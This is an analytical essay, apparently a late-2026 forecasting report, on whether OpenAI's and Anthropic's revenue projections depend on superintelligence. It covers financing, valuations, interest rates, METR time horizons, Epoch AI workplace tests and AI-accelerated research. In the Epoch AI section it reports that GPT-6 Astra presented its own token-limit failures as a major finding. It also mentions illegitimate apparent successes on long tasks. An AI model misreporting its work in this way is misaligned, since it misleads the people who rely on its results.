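OpenAI's plans leave less room for delay. In the presentation where it forecast $350 billion of revenue for 2030, OpenAI also projected computing costs of $856 billion and a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Financial Times reporting that Peterson cites. If the computing costs cover the same five years, they slightly exceed the $840 billion of revenue OpenAI expects over that period. Documents from earlier in the year projected $121 billion of computing costs and an $85 billion loss for 2028, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion*. OpenAI did not expect positive cash flow until after 2030.

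Amodei's test gives a worrying result for OpenAI. If the company's 2027 revenue only matched 2026's and every later year's forecast came true a year late, its revenue for the five years would fall from $840 billion to $526 billion. Without spending cuts, its cash deficit would more than double, from $278 billion to about $592 billion. The larger deficit would be almost five times the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026, the largest private fundraising in Silicon Valley's history.

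OpenAI could respond by delaying some data centers, but it needs them to earn the revenue it forecasts. In 2025, it had run-rate revenue of about $20 billion and 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity. Peterson estimates that eight sites planned or under construction would raise its capacity to about 9.6 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At 2025's revenue per gigawatt, that would support about $100 billion a year, less than the $105 billion OpenAI forecasts for 2027. To meet its forecast, OpenAI must find more capacity elsewhere or earn more from each gigawatt.

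Neither share prices nor computing contracts require superintelligence. But OpenAI needs investors to keep covering its losses for at least four more years, and some may do so only because they hope for superintelligence.

### How hopes for superintelligence can pay for ordinary sales

Suppose an investor buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company because they think it has a 5% chance of building superintelligence. The company uses the money to rent a data center. Superintelligence doesn't arrive, but the computers work equally well for running coding agents, so the company sells access to the agents instead. It could not have served these customers without the investor's money, even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

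Anthropic could switch much of its computing to serving customers. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic manages all its computing as one shared pool. It could double the amount that serves customers by moving 40% of what it uses for training, research and internal use, though it would then develop new models more slowly.

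So far, however, Anthropic's customers have covered nearly all of its costs. Zvi points out that by June 30, 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion of it. The unspent money still helped, because suppliers are more willing to sign ten-year contracts with a company that could keep paying for a year or two without any sales.

Lenders also have less reason than shareholders to pay for a small chance of superintelligence. Shareholders would gain enormously if Anthropic built a superintelligence and kept the profits, while lenders would receive the same interest as before. Anthropic borrows on the terms of an ordinary risky business. Its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and Zvi puts the yield on its junior debt, which it repays last, at around 8.5%.

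Some lenders have further protection. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. These lenders need to believe that Broadcom could pay, but they don't need to believe in superintelligence. Broadcom in turn is relying on Anthropic's growth.

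Indirect dependence therefore looks stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. If every investor learned that superintelligence was not coming, Anthropic could cut back its plans and keep operating on its sales and savings. OpenAI would have to persuade investors to fund a $278 billion deficit based only on expected income from subscriptions, advertising and coding agents. It might succeed, since $350 billion of revenue would be attractive without superintelligence, but it would probably raise less money on worse terms.

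### Contracts that mention AGI

At least one investor has written AGI into its investment terms. Amazon promised $50 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March, but $35 billion of Amazon's commitment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI, according to AI Central.

Amazon would owe OpenAI the $35 billion if OpenAI either listed its shares or reached AGI, so the payment doesn't depend on AGI alone. OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027, and Amazon would then owe the money even if AGI were decades away. The AGI condition matters only if OpenAI stays private, in which case OpenAI would have to reach AGI or replace the money, which equals about an eighth of its projected cash deficit.

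Contracts like this also need a definition of AGI that lawyers can apply. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI in their own agreement as AI systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Under a definition like that, very successful coding agents could count as AGI. Revenue would then be the evidence that AGI had arrived, and a forecast of enough profit would amount to a forecast of AGI as the contract defines it, whatever the systems could do.

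OpenAI and Microsoft have since made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depend less on AGI. Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Peterson, an April 2026 amendment continues the payments through 2030, up to a fixed total. Forecasters can account for a date and a dollar limit much more easily than for the arrival of AGI.

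### What company valuations say about investors' beliefs

If investors as a group expected superintelligence soon, we might see it in market prices. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay written in response to *AI 2027*, argues that prices in spring 2025 showed the opposite. It compares three companies:

| Company | Valuation in spring 2025 | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260 billion | Hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users |
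| Anthropic | $61.5 billion | A smaller business, strong in coding |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | No product until it builds superintelligence |

The essay assumes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had similar chances of building AGI or superintelligence, which would be worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars. If investors were paying for that chance, the three companies should have had similar valuations. But OpenAI was worth about four times as much as Anthropic, which makes more sense if investors mainly hoped it would become another Google or Facebook. If Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation was the price of a chance at superintelligence, the other $228 billion of OpenAI's $260 billion valuation was for its ordinary business.

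Valuations since then partly support this. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value in 2026, around the time it overtook OpenAI in sales. In June, PitchBook still listed Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, although a private company's valuation can stay the same for years because it hasn't sold new shares.

But the assumption of equal chances is weak. Safe Superintelligence has far less computing power than OpenAI, and OpenAI's users bring in money for research, so a strong ordinary business may also improve a company's chance of building superintelligence. Anthropic's rise fits either explanation, because its models improved as its sales grew.

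A low price also doesn't show whether investors think superintelligence is unlikely or merely unprofitable. If success were worth $100 trillion to Safe Superintelligence's owners, a price of $32 billion would imply a chance of about 1 in 3,000, ignoring any discount for waiting. But investors might think success much more likely and still pay only $32 billion if they expect rivals to catch up, governments to take control, or money to matter little afterward.

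The essay makes a similar point about Nvidia, then worth $2.5 trillion. A system as good as human engineers could design its own chips, so AGI should make Nvidia worthless. But Nvidia might sell an enormous number of chips before that happened, and customers might keep buying from it for years afterward.

The essay also predicted that investors would push AI companies away from building AI researchers, which it described as unprofitable, and toward products for offices and consumers. One reply was that investors had little power over OpenAI after Altman's victory over its board. The companies didn't have to choose, because coding agents became the industry's fastest-growing product and also speed up AI research.

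### The argument from interest rates

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish concluded from real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. They defined transformative AI as AI that either causes human extinction or makes the economy grow by more than 30% a year. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or who expect AI to kill everyone, have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. But long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% at the time.

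In a simple version of the standard formula, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect. If impatience is 1%, the rate is 3% when people expect growth of 2% and 31% when they expect growth of 30%. Even a 10% chance of 30% growth in a given year would raise the rate for that year from 3% to more than 5%. A 10% chance of extinction in a year would add about ten percentage points.

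Critics answer that workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. Investors may also be wrong, and the few who notice can't easily correct the price. They could bet on rising rates, but the bet might lose money for years, and it would be worthless if everyone died. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think markets usually know better than individual forecasters, but investors have little experience of pricing an event that has never happened.

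Rates could also rise for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, including heavy borrowing to build data centers, so a rise since 2023 would not prove that investors had come to expect explosive growth. If they did expect it, AI shares might gain less than we would predict, because higher rates make distant profits worth less today. In Peterson's calculation, raising the discount rate from 10% to 15% more than doubles the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic need in year ten.

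The argument's main limit for the revenue forecasts is that it considers only two extreme outcomes. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division could earn their combined forecast of $1.36 trillion in 2030 in an economy growing at close to its normal rate, since the total is only about 1.2% of world output. Investors can therefore expect hundreds of billions of dollars in AI revenue without expecting superintelligence to transform the economy.

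## What current systems can do and how fast they are improving

The largest revenue forecasts assume that AI will do far more office work in 2030 than it does now. The leading public models in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are very good at programming and mathematics. But when a small research organization tested them on its staff's work, neither model did any of the tasks well enough to replace an employee.

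### Time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's research, measures a model by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore completes half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

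METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A curve of this kind can be written as:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

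Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls. METR judged that some models probably have a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). If we use 16 hours and 3.5 hours, k is about 0.9 and the formula gives these results:

| Time the task takes an expert | Model's chance of success |
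|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 93% |
| 3.5 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 30% |

The top row is a rough estimate, because METR has too few short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. But it suggests why a long horizon doesn't let an employer leave a model unsupervised. A company that can't check the results may need the model to succeed 99% of the time, and at that level this model could handle only tasks of a few minutes. Programmers can check code by running it, so a coding agent that often fails is still worth paying for.

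Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks left that the best models couldn't do.

METR (2026) calculated that horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 131 days from 2023. Later data put the recent doubling time at 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert. Doubling every 129 days means growing about sevenfold a year. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, we can work out when the horizon would reach a working month or a working year:

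| Doubling time | 167 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| 129 days | June 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | March 2028 | Early 2030 |

METR (2026) cautioned in January that its time-horizon estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. A factor-of-two error shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only one doubling time, or four to six months. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they distort the trend. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, which inflates the longest horizon estimates.

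Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's original task set because only a handful of its 170 tasks took people more than five hours, and 97 came from a collection in which about a third of the tasks had solutions on the public internet. Models may therefore have seen some of the answers in training. METR has since added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

The kind of task matters most for revenue. Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon in programming would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on screen-based tasks.

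METR compares models with people who are new to the project, such as freelancers. An experienced employee would finish many of the tasks sooner. Models also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. METR's trend is therefore good evidence about future sales of coding agents, but much weaker evidence about sales to other customers, such as human resources departments.

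### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored each result against the requirements it would set for an employee. A model that met every requirement would score 100%, and Epoch AI would then be content to automate the task.

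In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65%. They did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgment. When Epoch AI asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's house style, the model produced a chart cluttered with information, while a human designer produced a simple one.

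GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

Epoch AI tested six newer models in November and graded their work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

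If the tasks and the grading stayed the same between the two rounds, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's didn't change. But a score of 82% doesn't mean 82% of the job is done, because models may meet the easy requirements first. The test also covers only a few tasks at one unusual employer.

An employer can save money with a model that can't yet work alone. Suppose a report takes an analyst eight hours to write. If a model drafts it and the analyst spends three hours correcting it, the employer saves five hours and may pay a good price for the draft. If correcting it takes seven hours, the employer saves only one, and the draft is worth very little. Improvements that reduce correction time can therefore raise revenue long before models can work alone.

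Revenue may rise faster once people no longer need to check a model's work. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. As recently as February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

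### Other tests of office work

Results on other tests are also mixed:

| Test | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AA-AnalystAgent | Answering questions from real spreadsheets and reports | GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts |
| OSWorld 2 | Operating a computer through its screen | Fable 5.1: 72.9%; GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming with an agent | GPT-6 Astra: 57.9%; Fable 5.1: 55.8% |
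| AutomationBench | Routine business processes | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4%; Fable 5.1: 31.4% |

The first row comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and the rest come from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

The analyst test is useful because it measures consistency. A model that answered every question correctly 91% of the time would answer the same question correctly five times in a row about 62% of the time. A finance department that used this model to run the same report every week would get a wrong number about once every eleven weeks, without knowing which week.

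Models are also getting faster and cheaper at office work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored lower. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, and Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about a twentieth of the cost. But Fable 5.2 did much better on Epoch AI's tasks, so a buyer would have to try both models to find out which is better for a particular job.

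There are no comparably recent results for freelance work. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. The best agent automated 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Those figures are out of date because models have improved so much since GPT-5, but the failures were similar to those at Epoch AI. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed.

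Better models add more value to some kinds of work than to others. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They therefore built a test of 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. If Kan, Megalaa and colleagues are right, revenue from the most expensive models will come from a few kinds of very valuable work, and customers will use cheap models for the rest.

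### Exhausted benchmarks and solved mathematics

On many older tests, models have almost no room left to improve. Understanding AI gives the typical example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the best score rose from 44% in 2020 to 86% in 2023 and 90% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

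Models have reached near-top scores on newer tests more quickly than on older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

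AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

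A system that can find mathematical proofs may still fail to produce a usable chart, because the two tasks have different requirements. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and a computer can check it. If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeded would be above 99.99%, and the failed attempts would waste only computing time. Developers can also use automatic checking to train a model, rewarding it for each correct answer.

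Office work often has no such check. If a report takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 54% of the time. Somebody has to read the report to find out whether it did, and running the model 10,000 times would give that person 10,000 reports to read. Many of the requirements, such as knowing what a client already understands, are also missing from the instructions.

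Even similar models have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. This unevenness is one reason people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mollick says this definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to replace most of an employer's staff.

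### How much AI research AI does

If AI could do all AI research, models might improve quickly enough to become superintelligent. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and took part in more than 90% of it, according to an index Anthropic publishes and Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

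The index comes from ratings of individual research tasks, none of which has yet received the top rating, full automation. The large rise since February partly reflects where Anthropic draws the line between helping with a task and leading it. If Claude improved slightly at many tasks just below the line, the share could jump. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of researchers' work instantly and gave no help with the rest, they would get only about 1.35 times as much done.

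METR (2026) used a formula from economics to estimate how much extra code speeds up research:

Research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spend on coding. If coding takes half of their time and AI lets them produce eight times as much code while they do the same amount of everything else, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding takes a quarter of their time, their output rises by a factor of 1.7.

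The formula assumes that AI helps only with code, which METR calls pessimistic. But the formula is also optimistic, because it treats extra code as a substitute for ideas and experiments. METR tried a more general formula that allows for limits on that substitution.

METR's 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data is better evidence than either calculation. METR estimated from an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes roughly 80% of the increase to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

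In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's extra output doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The effect is also hard to measure in trials. In its own trials, METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. METR (2026) reported in February that newer tools seemed to speed them up, but that its trial method had become unreliable.

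METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement, and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment more than they should need to. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining the speedup would help other developers go faster.

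But Anthropic's earlier public estimate of how much AI speeds up its research seems to have been too low. In August, the company said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga (2026). METR compared Anthropic's public report with internal data and concluded that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

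### Better methods and bigger computers

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

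If better methods matter most, AI that finds them could speed up progress before larger data centers are built. But researchers still need computers to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If AI proposes more experiments than Anthropic can run, progress will depend on picking the best ones. The research failures that Epoch AI found suggest that models are still poor at this.

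OpenAI has also published evidence of faster progress. In November it released figures for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5.2 (late 2025) but had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Most of OpenAI's progress before 2026 therefore seems to have come from later stages of training, and the first stage has now begun to improve again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artifact of how the company measured perplexity.

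Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That was about when developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI checked the result against four measures, and three showed an acceleration.

### Which forecasts need better models

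Tests of current models let us sort the revenue forecasts by how much more AI would have to improve:

| Forecast | What it needs from models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's consumer revenue in 2030: about $150 billion | Mostly abilities already on sale |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2028: $190–200 billion | Abilities already on sale might be enough, but only if prices hold up |
| OpenAI's sales to businesses and developers in 2030: $117.5 billion | Continued improvement |
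| Anthropic's revenue in 2030: $505 billion (New Street) or $685 billion (Goldman) | Continued improvement, including at work that is hard to check |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's run-rate revenue at the end of 2027: over $1 trillion (Aschenbrenner) | Faster improvement than now |

OpenAI's consumer forecast depends mainly on how many people use ChatGPT and how much advertisers will pay. Anthropic's 2028 revenue projection is about 2.4 times its October run rate. Companies that are just starting to use coding agents could supply much of that growth, since programmers can already give models tasks that used to take a day. The main risk is that prices will fall, since Anthropic will need better models to keep charging as much once open-weight models catch up with today's Claude.

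The forecasts for 2030 require models to do work that they now do badly. Even on the slower trend, time horizons in programming would exceed a working year by then, so task length is unlikely to be the obstacle. But to reach Goldman's figure, AI would have to do between 5% and 24% of the world's office work, depending on its price, and much of that work resembles Epoch AI's tasks more than METR's. Models would not have to become better than the best experts, but they would have to get better at judgment and at using ordinary software, where improvement is less certain than in coding.

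Aschenbrenner's forecast leaves much less time. On the faster trend, the 50% horizon would be about 170 hours in mid-2027. If the gap between the two horizons stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be about 37 hours, or roughly a week of programming. A model with that horizon would be extremely valuable to software companies, but it would fall well short of the AI Aschenbrenner expects, which could do the work of whole departments. For his forecast to be right, models would have to improve faster than this or become much more reliable at other kinds of work, and customers would have to start using them almost immediately.

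### Does the trend lead to superintelligence?

The argument that AI can speed up its own development starts from METR's estimate that AI has already helped to nearly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, and that its contribution is growing. The resulting models are better and can do more of the next round of research. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times and is not confident in that conclusion.

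Informed people have also tended to underestimate AI. Zvi notes that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026. On this view, the mistakes Epoch AI found are the ones left after models learned to avoid many others, and models will probably learn to avoid these too.

The opposing argument is that the last part of research will be the hardest to automate. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the other 5% at their old speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast. If people still had to do 30%, it could go at most 3.3 times as fast. People would still have to choose questions, judge surprising results and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra failed at this kind of work when it mistook its own token limit for a discovery. Models that rate their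 own work above better human work would also be bad at deciding which of their ideas to build on.

Some of the recent pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the 2026 update, attributes it to a rapid increase in the computing used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. A developer can raise reinforcement learning's share of its computing fiftyfold, from 1% to 50%, but after that the share can at most double. The essay therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November findings are evidence against a slowdown in 2026, at least at Anthropic.

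The measurements can't yet show whether the pace of progress keeps rising or has only moved to a higher level. If Anthropic continues to make two years' worth of progress every year, its models will improve quickly but at a steady rate. If the pace rose to four years' worth, then eight, recursive self-improvement could lead to superintelligence within a few years. Zvi acknowledges that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change. The evidence for continuing acceleration comes mostly from a few unreleased models built over about six months.

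AI companies could still meet the 2030 revenue forecasts if their models' judgment remains weak. A law firm could have AI read every contract while its lawyers decide what to tell the client, and it would still pay for a lot of AI use. The forecasts would be harder to meet if models also stayed unreliable at routine work, because employers would have to pay people to check everything. That would limit how much work they gave the models and how much they would pay for it.

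## How a forecaster should weigh claims that superintelligence is near

Some well-informed people think AI will speed up its own development enough to produce superintelligence in 2027. A revenue forecaster needs a rough probability that they are right and an estimate of what superintelligence would do to sales.

### What people claimed in 2026

The most detailed of the short forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

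Their main evidence is METR's finding that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speedup. They conclude from it that AI by itself has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways, including these:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgment in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
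| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The four dates are not independent, because all rely on recent data about AI's effect on research, much of it from Anthropic. If Anthropic's speedup is temporary, all four are probably too early. The February date is also doubtful because it comes from the group's model, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that something in that model is wrong. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

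Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). He means AI powerful enough to overthrow a government, and he relies on METR's estimate and AI's recent results in mathematics. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

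Larger groups of experts gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey with a demanding definition of AGI. The system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median date was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

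Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' 25% chance of AGI by 2039 falls to about 20%. Respondents were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives.

The panel was too cautious about software. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. This is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but not by decades, because success at programming is weak evidence of success in hundreds of other occupations.

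Survey dates also depend on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. But nearly all the dates have moved closer. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Metaculus forecasts for some definitions of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five.

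Sam Altman was talking about the economy when he said on a podcast in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", a remark reported in Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. Bai (2026) explains in *Altman ammette* that the host had asked about a prediction by the head of Shopify that every company would be open to challenge in 2026. Altman replied that he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt software businesses soon after its release in 2023, but people had kept buying from the same companies. He gave no new dates for AGI, and a month earlier he had called it very close, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

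The two remarks are compatible, and the one about customers matters more for revenue. Altman had a motive to blame customers for being slow, because OpenAI's sales were then growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. But he also blamed the industry's failure to find the right product, which is harder to dismiss as an excuse.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Heads of AI companies have often predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five prominent predictions it had settled by September. AI did reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site also marks down Dario Amodei for predicting that AI would write 90% of code and Altman for predicting that agents would join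 the workforce in 2025.

Five predictions are very few, and the site chooses the loudest ones, which tend to be bold. Altman's looks about a year early rather than simply wrong, given how quickly sales of coding agents grew in 2026. That fits a rule of thumb from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Over the previous 18 months, what company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18. Todd found that nearly everyone else was too slow, including superforecasters and Todd himself:

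| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*: the leading company's run-rate revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
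| Todd: leading developers' run-rate revenue at the end of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so the comparison supports a position Todd already held. Many of the examples also come from mathematics and coding, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and too low on a test of computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual).

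The last row of the table matters most here because a forecaster can be right that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong about how fast customers will pay for it. Todd greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics but probably overestimated sales, even allowing for developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

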